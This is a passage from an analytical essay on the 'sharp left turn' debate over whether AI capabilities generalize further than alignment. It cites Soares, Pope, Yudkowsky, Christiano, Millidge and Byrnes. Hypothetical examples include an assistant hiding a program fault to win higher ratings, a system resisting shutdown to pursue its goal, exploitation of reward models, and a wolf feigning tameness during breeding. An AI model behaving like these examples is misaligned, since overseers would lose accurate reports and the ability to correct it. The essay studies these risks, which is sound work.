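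He also rejected the assumption that two similar-looking events must be informative about each other. Most pairs of facts aren't. He can't learn about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the pattern of dust on his pillow, for example. To learn about AI from evolution, he would first work out what caused the events in each case, then identify the causes they share and ask what those causes predict for AI. He accepts that some causes are shared. In both cases, more powerful optimization that runs for longer produces more progress. This rule predicts an abrupt leap in evolution, where culture suddenly made about a billion times more optimization usable, but a continuation of the present trend in AI development, where computation grows from one model to the next.

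Mowshowitz had argued that the car company in Pope's story, which used landmines as hubcaps, might share a richer cause of failure with other companies. He said that if such a company had come to dominate the market, we would have learned something about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes a shared cause. The clowns in his story fitted landmines because they were insane, so we can learn about other manufacturers from their record only if those manufacturers are insane in a similar way.

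Pope has the stronger argument about method. How similar two events look is a poor guide to how much we can learn about one from the other, and a causal account is better when one is available. But Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, because no causal account of human origins is certain enough to reduce the evidence to zero.

### What a defender loses without evolution

Part of the human example survives Pope's argument. Evolution produced a general intelligence, so general intelligence is possible, which Pope accepts. A defender can also still use the human case to illustrate how large a change in ability can be.

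Without human evolution, the concern has no recorded case of the leap in ability. Soares used that case to answer people who expect larger actors to have slightly weaker systems first, so he needs another reason to think that one system could become so much more capable than the rest. The commenter who defined the turn by a level of ability needs another reason to think that the change at that level is abrupt. Human evolution had also seemed to show both the leap and the failure of values in a single species, so a defender of the concern must now explain separately why the two should occur together.

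Dropping the analogy with human evolution weakens the claim about values less, partly because other comparisons can replace it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes, who takes the danger seriously, first presents the case through that analogy and then argues that it is not a great one. He prefers a thought experiment in which a demigod called Ev takes the place of natural selection. Ev designs humans on purpose, wants them to have high genetic fitness and gives them brains that learn during their lifetimes. Ev can foresee and plan, so the objection that evolution was blind no longer applies. But a thought experiment can show only that a failure is conceivable, not that it is common.

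*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that direct evidence should replace the comparison with evolution. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody should use that fact to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine when there are reports from the war itself. The comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little other evidence, but it no longer is now that people can study trained AI systems. This is clearly right for questions about existing systems. A defender will object that Soares's prediction concerns systems *after* the turn, so tests on today's models are more like casualty reports from a border skirmish before the war begins. The objection has some force, but it applies just as well to evidence from early humans, who are even less like a future AI than today's models are.

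A defender who has given up the evidence from evolution also has to check that the starting figure doesn't already include it. In the calculation above, 0.30 was the probability of G before considering human history. Many people who would now give a similar figure have known the story of apes, rockets and condoms for years, and it may already be part of their estimate. Removing it would lower an estimate of 0.30 to about 0.18 if they had treated the leap as 1.9 times more likely under general causes, or to about 0.02 if they had treated it as 19 times more likely. Fernandez can say that his figure would not change, because he got it from a theory of agency. Anyone who first came to believe in the sharp left turn through the human example can't say the same until they have worked out what they would have believed without it.

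## Why general reasoning might carry over to new situations further than trained values

A defender of the sharp left turn concern can give up the evidence from human evolution and still argue from how learning works, whatever the source of a system's abilities. A system keeps discovering its mistakes about the world through experience, but nothing similar reveals that a goal which matched the intended one during training differs from it in new situations. A capable system also has reasons to get around restrictions that stand in the way of its goal.

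*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the prediction into claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that an AI's capabilities will generalize to many fields it wasn't trained in. The second is that alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail during this transition. The third is that people won't manage to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't find a remedy. Two further claims are optional. Capabilities might improve in all fields at once, and they might do so abruptly.

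The argument from learning mainly supports the claim that alignment techniques will fail. It also gives some reason to expect capabilities to generalize far, but hardly any reason to expect the abrupt change that would make the turn sharp.

### How experience corrects beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how beliefs differ from goals in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Questions about what the world is like and which actions will change it have more or less one set of right answers. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so "reality hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase, and gradient descent corrects the error. A bad method of forming beliefs leads to many wrong predictions, so training tends to repair the method too.

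Soares likens the lessons shared by different kinds of training to the laws of arithmetic. Someone who learns to pool four people's apples and share them out can do the same with coins. Likewise, a system that learns to weigh evidence in a strategy game can use that skill to find a fault in a program.

This makes general ability easy to train, even by accident. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of developers who want a model to memorize weather records but feed it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be bad at reciting weather records, but it will know more. Even a model that cheats on its tests may have to become cleverer to avoid getting caught.

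Correction also continues after training ends. Suppose flawed training data has given a model the habit of expecting the answer to any logarithm problem to begin with the digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. To get the program working, the model traces the error and recalculates without relying on the habit. Its developers don't need to know about the habit. This works best where mistakes have visible consequences, so a system could keep false beliefs much longer in fields where it takes decades to learn whether an idea was right.

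### Why training can leave the goal undetermined

Now suppose the flaw is in what the model wants. Its developers meant to teach it kindness, but their data also rewarded flattery, so it now wants both to be kind and to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices this, it might dislike the wish for dependent users and try to suppress it, or it might decide it can do without kindness. Its current desires determine which it does, because a desire that differs from what the developers intended doesn't make a program crash or a prediction fail.

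We can state the difference between goals and beliefs formally. Let U be the objective that the developers intend, and V some other objective. Suppose that U and V rank the available options in the same order in every training situation, so that U(a) > U(b) exactly when V(a) > V(b). A system that pursues U and an equally able one that pursues V then make the same choices and get the same scores, so the scores can't favour either objective. The developers get whichever objective the training process happens to find more easily.

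If two models of the world, M and N, make the same predictions throughout training but later give different probabilities to some observation o, then seeing o multiplies the odds of M against N by P(o | M) ÷ P(o | N). The system can make that observation without any help, and so begin to tell the two models apart. An objective makes no predictions, so there is no such ratio for two objectives U and V.

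In a hypothetical example, developers train an assistant on 100 cases. In each case, the answer that does what the user wants is also the answer the user will rate highly, so an assistant pursuing either objective would score 100 out of 100. Some of the cases involve booking appointments at an office, always on weekdays. The assistant's experience so far is consistent both with the office opening every day and with it closing on Sundays.

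In case 101, the user asks for a Sunday appointment to demonstrate a program that the assistant wrote. The booking fails, and the assistant learns that the office closes on Sundays. It also finds a fault in the program. The user would want to know about the fault, but would give three stars to an assistant that admitted it and five to one that kept quiet. If the assistant pursues high ratings, it keeps quiet, and any further training on that five-star rating strengthens the wrong disposition. If the user finds the fault and gives one star, the assistant learns that this user checks its work. That belief is true, but it might only lead the assistant to hide the next fault better.

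Real training would be harder for developers than this example, which assumes that the ratings in the first 100 cases were right. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI list that people who rate answers make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns their ratings perfectly also learns the errors. If users preferred a flattering mistake to the truth in three of the 100 cases, an assistant that pursued ratings would score 100 and one that did what users really wanted would score 97. Training would then favour the wrong objective even before the assistant faced a new situation.

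Some critics reply that developers can correct errors in values too. They train models on human preferences, collect large amounts of data about safe behaviour, and can add examples wherever they find a problem. This is right, and it narrows the asymmetry. Labelling case 101 correctly separates the two objectives, but somebody has to see the case and know the right answer, whereas the closed office needed no supervisor. Commercial pressure may not be enough to make developers look. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's list, agrees with him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time.

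More training data closes only part of the gap. Suppose two objectives conflict in a share p of the situations from which developers draw their training cases. The probability that n independently drawn cases include no conflict is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that probability is about 37% for 100 cases and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 10,000, so with 10,000 cases the developers will almost certainly see conflicts and then need only judge them correctly. But if the objectives conflict only in situations that the training cannot include, p is zero and the probability of seeing no conflict is 1, however many cases the developers collect.

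Yudkowsky thinks the situations that matter most will be missing from training. Nobody can safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to overpower its operators and then penalize it for trying, and a weak system never has that opportunity. Developers can simulate the opportunity, but a system may behave differently when it is real.

Soares thinks good reasoning is something like an attractor, a state that a process approaches from many starting points, and pictures it as a well into which many different systems slide. What the system is trying to achieve is a free parameter, meaning that the pull towards good reasoning leaves it open. A pendulum hanging from a trolley on a level rail behaves in a similar way. Friction will eventually leave it hanging straight down however anyone pushes it, but its final place along the rail depends on the pushes. Soares sees no equally strong pull towards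 the goals that developers want.

This view assumes that a system's reasoning and its goal are separate enough for the reasoning to settle while the goal varies. That is true of a chess program, which would play to lose if somebody reversed the sign of its scoring function, but it may not be true of a system made up of thousands of overlapping habits, some of which are both skills and preferences.

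Ronny Fernandez argues from description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. He thinks good reasoning has a short description and human values have a long one. If training favours short descriptions, it should find good reasoning long before it finds human values. In an idealized version, a solution of length L gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

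Yudkowsky makes the related claim that a fairly simple core explains why general intelligence works and that alignment has no such core. But the clearest example of reasoning with a short description is *ideal* reasoning, which would consider every hypothesis and plan and take impossibly long to run. Reasoning that works on a real computer needs shortcuts, and nobody knows how long a description of good ones would be.

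### Why a capable system might drop its restrictions

Developers might avoid having to teach a system all human values by building one that accepts correction, which alignment researchers call corrigible. Yudkowsky considers this the more promising approach but still expects it to fail. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and they didn't find one.

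Yudkowsky compares a restriction of this kind to an exception in arithmetic. Somebody teaches a system to add correctly but to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The exception may hold for the problems used in training. But a system that understands arithmetic also knows that 222 + 222 is 444, and if 444 equals 555, dividing both by 111 gives 4 = 5. The better the system reasons, the more of its knowledge conflicts with the exception. For a similar reason, Soares expects the shutdown training at his imaginary company, OpenMind, to give way to the system's incentive to survive.

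The comparison overstates the case in one respect, because a restriction on action isn't a false statement. A chess player who promises never to move one of the rooks will lose more games, but the promise doesn't contradict any law of logic. A player who cares only about winning will be tempted to break it, while one who cares about keeping promises won't look for a way around it. Similarly, a restriction is an obstacle only to a system that doesn't value what the restriction protects. Whether a capable system drops its restrictions therefore depends largely on whether training gave it the intended values, and the argument about shutdown gives a system further reason to drop them only if training has already gone wrong.

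Christiano also gives less weight than Yudkowsky to MIRI's unsuccessful search. He says that few people have worked on the problem and that MIRI would probably have failed at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

### Millidge's case that alignment carries over further

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He was responding to a passing remark in a technical paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the system it helps to train. A reward model is a network that learns from human ratings to score a system's outputs, and developers use its scores in reinforcement learning. Millidge thinks the remark applies much more widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

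Some of Millidge's reasons come from engineering. Reward models are often small additions to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers rarely put much effort into them, yet they work well. Other reasons are theoretical. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, just as it takes one multiplication to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 but many attempts to find those factors. A judge who is unsure about an outcome can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, whereas somebody trying to achieve an outcome has to explore and handle uncertainty in just the right way. Millidge adds that people seldom get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones, and that young children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

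In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes uses a deadly plague to illustrate the argument that if developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover things that neither people nor the AI can yet do. He has no idea how to make such a plague, but he opposes making one.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) supports part of this. In one experiment, an evaluator trained on human judgements about the easier problems in a standard mathematics collection (levels 1 to 3) could usefully score attempted solutions to the harder ones (levels 4 and 5). But mathematics has definite right answers against which mistakes can be checked, so the result is weaker evidence about whether judgements of value would carry over as well.

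Millidge also has a good answer to Fernandez. People love to discuss their values, so a language model learns a great deal about them from ordinary text. Even the shortest full description of human values may be enormous, but it could be short for someone who already has a picture of the world, just as a street address is enough for someone with a map. Training costs suggest something similar. Teaching OpenAI's language model GPT-3 about the world cost millions of dollars, but adapting it to summarize text cost only thousands.

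A good model of the world also makes the wrong goals easy to specify. "What the raters approve of" is about as easy to specify as "what the users want", and it fits the ratings better whenever raters make mistakes. In the idealized version of training, an objective whose description is three bits shorter gets eight times the weight. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* applies the same reasoning to the preference for simplicity that helps neural networks generalize. The simplest algorithm that fits the data probably contains a good description of the world, but it probably doesn't aim for the good things that the data describes, because an algorithm that did would miss some chances to score higher. Christiano concedes something similar. He thinks that even a system that learns from examples of someone trying to be nice is more likely to end up imitating whatever process produced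 the examples than to acquire a general habit of niceness.

In Millidge's example, children are good at knowing what *they* want, but alignment concerns whether they want what their parents tried to teach them. A child who has learned to hate vegetables, despite every effort at home, will recognize and reject an unfamiliar vegetable at once, so that child's values have generalized perfectly. The more serious worry about AI is that training instils other values, which resemble good ones in familiar situations and then carry over very well to new ones. The slogan "capabilities generalize further than alignment" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that good values stop working in new situations.

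A system may also understand human values without acting on them. Byrnes agrees with the optimists that a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful could guide an AI in a wide range of situations, but asks whether the AI has one. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training would instil values in the parts of a system that act from habit rather than by planning. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI would be ignorant of what people want, which was a serious worry in the early literature, but a much weaker reason to think that the AI would care what they want.

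Developers can try to make up for this by letting a separate judge steer the system, but the system's search can find the judge's errors. Suppose the judge scores 9,999 plans in 10,000 correctly but gives the remaining one, which is harmful, a higher score than any good plan. The judge would almost always be right about a plan picked at random, but a system that searches through a million plans will find about 100 of the harmful ones and choose one of them, because they have the highest scores. The judge could avoid this by scoring unfamiliar plans pessimistically, as Millidge suggests, but only if it could detect that they were unfamiliar.

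Millidge himself warns that a system optimizing directly against a reward model, with nothing to restrain it, could find inputs on which the reward model fails, especially since the system is usually much larger. Developers often restrain the system by penalizing outputs that the original language model would have been very unlikely to produce. This keeps the search close to cases the reward model can evaluate reliably, but it also rules out some of the new ideas that would make a more capable system worth having. Christiano is most hopeful about reward functions that become smarter alongside the system they train.

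A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that goals based on concepts should carry over further than goals based on sensations, which is a better reason for optimism than the size of reward models. A liking for sweetness no longer reliably leads people to calories once diet cola exists, but a person who cares about fairness can apply the concept to an inheritance, a football match or a new type of contract. Language models have many such concepts, and if developers could tie a model's motivation to the right one, Millidge's conclusion would follow. But they would need to know which concept they had tied it to, and good behaviour in training doesn't show this when two concepts would lead to the same behaviour there.

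### Ngo's question about timing

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a different problem in the comments under Soares's post. He granted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals both have a logical structure, but asked why an AI should become coherent about its goals before it becomes superhuman at science, or at around the same time. If superhuman science came much earlier, people could get a lot of help, including with alignment, from systems that had no settled wish to avoid shutdown.

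Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky would answer that the two structures are basically the same, and he doubted that this would be enough. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level. Somebody who knew this before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people would soon produce huge amounts of energy and therefore huge amounts of matter. The prediction would have been wrong because the speed of light is so large. By E = mc², producing 70 kilograms of matter, about the mass of a person, takes at least 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, the energy released by 1,500 one-megaton bombs. Knowing that two things are deeply connected therefore isn't enough to predict how long after one the other will arrive.

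A defender can reply that doing difficult science involves pursuing goals. A system that develops a new drug must choose experiments, notice when a supplier fails to deliver and find another. An operator who wants to stop the project is also an obstacle, and a general skill at overcoming obstacles applies to operators unless the system's goal excludes them. Plans that can't cope with interference don't work well in difficult fields, so training for results should produce systems that resist interference.

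This reply shows that the skills probably arrive together, but not that the motives do. A system could spend a week working around every problem in an experiment and have no goals once the experiment ended. Soares says that a system needn't fall very far into the well to do impressive things, since people are much better than chimpanzees at a great many skills and still aren't very orderly thinkers in an absolute sense. Many scientists have made great discoveries while their goals were muddled, and if AI is similar, it could surpass them while its own goals are just as muddled.

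Ngo's question is compatible with the asymmetry between beliefs and goals. In Vika and colleagues' terms, he is challenging the claim that alignment techniques will fail *during* the transition to far-reaching capabilities. They might instead fail much later, after people had studied capable systems and learned from them. A claim about timing requires a value for the equivalent of Ngo's constant, which neither side has measured.

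### Breeding instead of natural selection

Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak comparison for AI training, because people can shape training deliberately, and he proposes animal breeding as a better one. He guesses that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably show these traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, it might plausibly break down only once their abilities were far beyond those of current humans. He describes this conclusion as tentative.

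Dogs are the obvious test because people have bred them partly for alignment with humans. They have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and the breeds that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression. AI developers also have advantages over dog breeders. A breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear in a litter, while gradient descent improves the whole network with each batch of examples. A language model can also represent a complicated idea like "what people want from a companion animal", which no dog's genome contains.

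But people might not be happy with the plans of a superintelligent dog. It might love its owner and still conclude that the best possible world is full of dogs, each with an ideal owner who never goes to work. Actual humans might have no place in such a world. People who bred dogs for life in a human household would have had no reason to test for this.

Selective breeding has also gone wrong by producing what the test measured instead of what the breeder wanted. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimistic speaker mentions that when scientists selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimistic speaker answers that these results would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought about what the test rewarded.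 She adds that AI developers can supervise far more closely than any breeder, with billions of examples of the behaviour they want.

A tiger's bright orange fur looks like poor camouflage in a green forest, but its prey can't easily distinguish orange from green. The prey's eyes were the test of the tiger's camouflage, so its colour could vary in ways they couldn't detect. Developers who shape a network through tests may have similar blind spots, and thinking about the tests may not solve the problem because the developers don't know where those blind spots are.

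The tiger example doesn't account for the bias of neural network training towards simple solutions. Because of this bias, the features that nobody tests don't vary at random. A network that fits a billion examples will usually treat the next case in the simplest way that is consistent with them. This helps only if the simplest objective that fits the examples is the intended one, and the raters' mistakes give some reason to fear that it isn't. So the breeding comparison makes failure look less inevitable than the comparison with natural selection did, but it doesn't show which objective a particular course of training will produce.

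Christiano also denies that developers will ever need to carry alignment across a single leap from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent and correct the problems they find. This directly contradicts the optional claim that the change is abrupt, and it weakens the claim that people can't intervene. If new options appear a few at a time, most conflicts between the intended objective and rival objectives will show up while people can still recognize them.

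Christiano accepts that this method has one limit that dog breeders never faced. Above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all do well in training, because a good score would help protect their influence. Dogs didn't know that people were breeding them. A wolf that did know could have acted tame for as long as people were choosing which wolves would have cubs, and the breeders would have recorded steady progress. They would have needed some way to examine motives other than by watching behaviour. Researchers are trying to develop such methods for neural networks by studying how they work inside, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about their chances of success.

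## Where capability gains could come from after pretraining on human text

Christiano's plan of correcting a system while it gradually becomes more intelligent depends on how quickly its later gains arrive. If the system has already learned what it can from human culture during pretraining, those gains should come slowly. Two replies to Pope accept his account of human history but still predict larger gains. The first is that models have been trained on nearly all human text but have learned little of what it contains, so a better learner could gain a great deal from the same text. The second, from Steven Byrnes, is that people kept producing new knowledge after culture began to accumulate, and a future AI could do the same.

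### A threshold of understanding

A commenter on Pope's essay agreed that culture caused the human leap, but doubted that AI had already benefited in the same way. Early humans had hardly any culture to learn from, whereas an AI has the whole internet, so a system that became able to use it properly might gain even more than they did. Forum writers call such a stock of knowledge a culture overhang.

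The commenter points to the scientific revolution as a second turning point in human history. Much of culture works even though nobody understands it. For example, people can avoid poisoning themselves by following elaborate rules for preparing a food, without knowing what the rules are for. Science requires at least some people to understand deeply what they are doing, which lets them build one insight on another. The commenter suspects that AI will reach a similar threshold, after which everything it has read suddenly becomes more useful.

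This reply depends on a distinction between learning potential (how well someone learns) and acquired competence (what they can do after years of learning). Two ten-year-olds may score 95% and 100% on the same school tests. If the higher scorer is a little more curious and a slightly better judge of books, she reads more, chooses better books and connects more of what she reads. By the end of university, she may be far ahead even in the other child's best subject.

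The commenter also imagines uploading their own 12-year-old mind to a virtual world, copying it many times, and giving the copies the entire internet and 1,000 years to produce something new and useful. The commenter expects little from these copies, which would not age. The commenter thinks copies made at 19 would probably fail too, but might produce something extremely useful because they might be mature enough to plan flexibly and divide the work sensibly. Nobody can run this experiment, so it shows only that a threshold is conceivable.

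A gradual rise in learning potential could produce a jump in competence. If each insight leads a learner, on average, to m more, then one insight produces a total of 1 + m + m² + … insights, counting itself, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is less than 1. The total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99, and it has no limit once m reaches 1. But developers would see the total climbing as m approached 1, and growth just past the threshold would start slowly. With m at 1.01, the number of new insights per round takes about 70 rounds to double, which is over a year if a round takes a week and a little more than an hour if it takes a minute.

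Another commenter doubted that a grasp of scientific thinking would make such a difference. Plenty of moderately intelligent people use the scientific method well, yet much cleverer people still easily beat them in pure mathematics. So a system that had only just grasped the method would hardly be a superhuman threat. The commenter took one part of the threshold reply more seriously, which was that a model able to tell good text from bad might discount the bad text it had learned from and improve abruptly. Developers can make this gain more gradual by using each model to filter or write the training data for the next.

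Filtering smooths the jump if the ability to judge text improves gradually. If good judgement emerges suddenly, the first model that has it will filter far better than its predecessor, and the jump will appear one model later.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Research on reinforcement learning partly tests the threshold reply, because it can show whether pretrained models have abilities that they seldom use. Most of this research uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, so that a program can reward right answers automatically. Researchers compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the same model after reinforcement learning. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts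 is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per attempt will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As training continued, scores on a single attempt rose, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they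 could already produce, but also made them lose some others. Distillation, which trains a model on the solutions of a stronger one, did add new abilities.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since a model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes get the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of school problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still rejects the measure and counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning helps at every value of k. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all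 the tests.

A better explanation comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what the model had been trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a small model (100 million weights) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths and counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 steps, the model got better at single attempts but gained nothing at pass@128. Reinforcement learning with problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on the longer problems by up to 42%. Reinforcement learning with problems far beyond the model's ability did not produce such gains.

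Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular kind of story appeared in the pretraining data. When simple examples of it made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't extend the model's skills to that kind of story, but 1% was enough. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning can build longer chains from familiar parts but has trouble when the parts are missing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes work in which reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only after other training had supplied the basic skills.

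Reinforcement learning can't reinforce successful attempts if the model never produces any. A common algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If the model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 1.6% of the time. The rest of the time, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a little guidance from a teacher, and reports gains from pass@1 through pass@256. But the most advanced models have no stronger model to teach them. They would have to improve without one, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, with developers regularly selecting problems that the model has just become able to solve some of the time.

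Longer reinforcement learning brings modest gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a small model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly, and a further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. But the base model could already solve all 29 problems whose answers reinforcement learning had corrected, if given 64 attempts at each.

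*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest position on this side, that pretraining sets the ceiling and later training can only draw out what is already there. Even if correct, this position counts against premise 3 of the one-time-harvest argument, that the gain from culture can be taken only once, because a model that needs further training to use what it has read did not take the whole gain during pretraining. The position does support premise 4, that no large reserve remains, because it implies a limit on what pretraining left unused. But if reinforcement learning adds new abilities, as it did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, premise 4 is doubtful too.

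The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, the chance is still only 0.5%, but at 99% it is 61%. The model can now prove something that it couldn't in practice prove before, though one could say the proof was latent in the base model all along, since its probability was never zero. Most of the improvement comes late, roughly as the threshold reply predicts, but anyone who measured reliability on single steps would have expected it.

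None of these experiments found a point at which everything in a model's training text became useful all at once. They used fairly small models and problems that people already knew how to solve, so they couldn't have found the threshold the commenter has in mind.

### Byrnes on selection and accumulation

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes divides progress into three processes: generating new variants, selecting those that work better, and accumulating the survivors so that later variants can build on them. Evolution does this through mutation, survival and inheritance. In science, people propose ideas, reject the bad ones and put the rest in textbooks for later scientists to build on. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning.

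Byrnes thinks Pope explains how people generate and pass on ideas but leaves out selection and accumulation. This is a little unfair to Pope's account of human history, which depends on accumulation. It is a better criticism of what Pope says about AI, because a model trained on all the textbooks can't necessarily write the next edition. Such a model would be very useful if a person did the selecting, but without one Byrnes expects nonsense to proliferate, like the misleading AI-generated pictures that have turned up in image searches.

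Ideas can be selected by experiment or by judgement. Natural selection relies entirely on experiment. Mathematicians relied on judgement for thousands of years before computer programs could check proofs. They noticed whether an idea was plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already knew, and they got better at this with practice. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. Most research uses both methods, and he compares experiments to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel.

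Byrnes rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI would have to gather new data from a field before it became much better there. Some scientists have always made far more progress per measurement than others, because they knew which measurements to make and what to conclude from them. Often the data are already in published papers but nobody has analysed them well, which Byrnes says happens all the time in his own neuroscience work. If so, an AI with better judgment could extract some of the knowledge that people have missed in the human record, without doing any experiments.

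Byrnes anticipates the cynical objection that human discernment may not be worth much, because people have made the least progress in philosophy, economics and military strategy, where experiments rarely settle anything. He sees some truth in this but thinks it goes much too far. His argument doesn't depend on rejecting the objection, because he claims only that a system with all three processes could go far beyond existing knowledge, whichever method of selection it used. But if the objection is even partly right, an AI with human-like discernment would advance quickly in some subjects and make little progress in others.

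Byrnes also denies that the human leap was a "one-time transition from zero-science to nonzero-science". Someone who last saw humans 100,000 years ago would find the present astonishing, and he is confident that the next 100,000 years would astonish them even more. Human brains have hardly changed in the past 100,000 years, and nobody outside the species gave people larger brains or new training data, as developers do for language models. Yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

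Pope could accept most of this. In his account, culture caused a one-time increase in the speed at which knowledge grows, and knowledge has kept growing at the higher speed ever since. So Byrnes is right that the gains from autonomous learning don't run out, but a sharp left turn also requires a change of speed. For AI, that change would come when systems no longer had to wait for people to select their ideas.

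How large that change would be depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose an AI needs an hour to produce an idea and a person needs nine hours to judge it. If the AI could judge the idea equally well in an hour, each cycle would take two hours instead of ten, and progress would be five times faster. If each idea also needed a 90-hour experiment, the cycle would shrink only from 100 hours to 92. So it matters whether Byrnes or Pope is right about experiments. Byrnes would bet that the transition takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

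### Pope's loop and where it stalls

Pope described how an AI could improve without new human data in the comments under Mowshowitz's reply. Developers train a model on some data and sample its output. A classifier then picks the best samples. The classifier can be anything that tells better samples from worse ones, such as another model, a person, or a program that runs the model's code and scores the result. The developers train a new model on the selected samples and repeat the process. The new model may also make a better classifier.

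Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, 2% are convincing mistakes and 88% are obvious mistakes. The classifier can't distinguish convincing mistakes from good answers, so it accepts 90% of both, along with 30% of the obvious mistakes. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, the share of good answers rises from 10% to 24% after one round, 46% after two and 76% after four. It can never exceed 83%, because there will always be one convincing mistake for every five good answers. If the classifier accepts convincing mistakes slightly more often than good answers, they will eventually make up nearly all of the model's answers.

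Pope expects that in most subjects the classifier's scores will drift away from real quality and the improvement will stop. Board games and formal mathematics are exceptions, because the rules of a game determine who won and a computer can check every step of a proof. He says the world would look extremely different if anybody had a robust and easy way to tell which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies was better.

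Byrnes and Pope therefore agree that self-improvement can go only as far as good judgement allows. Byrnes adds that judgement can improve without an external check, as it did among mathematicians who had no proof-checking software. Pope allows for a better classifier in each round of his loop, but doesn't expect this to prevent the stall in most subjects. The mathematicians' example somewhat supports Byrnes, because something must have kept them from filling their textbooks with convincing mistakes. But it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build whatever did so into an AI.

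### AI mathematics in 2026

In his January 2025 essay, Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. He also claimed more generally that publicly available models did not have all three processes to any significant degree. They could detect that an idea was wrong, but could not remove it from their permanent knowledge as a person would.

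The claim about conjectures is now out of date. Progress was modest at first. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

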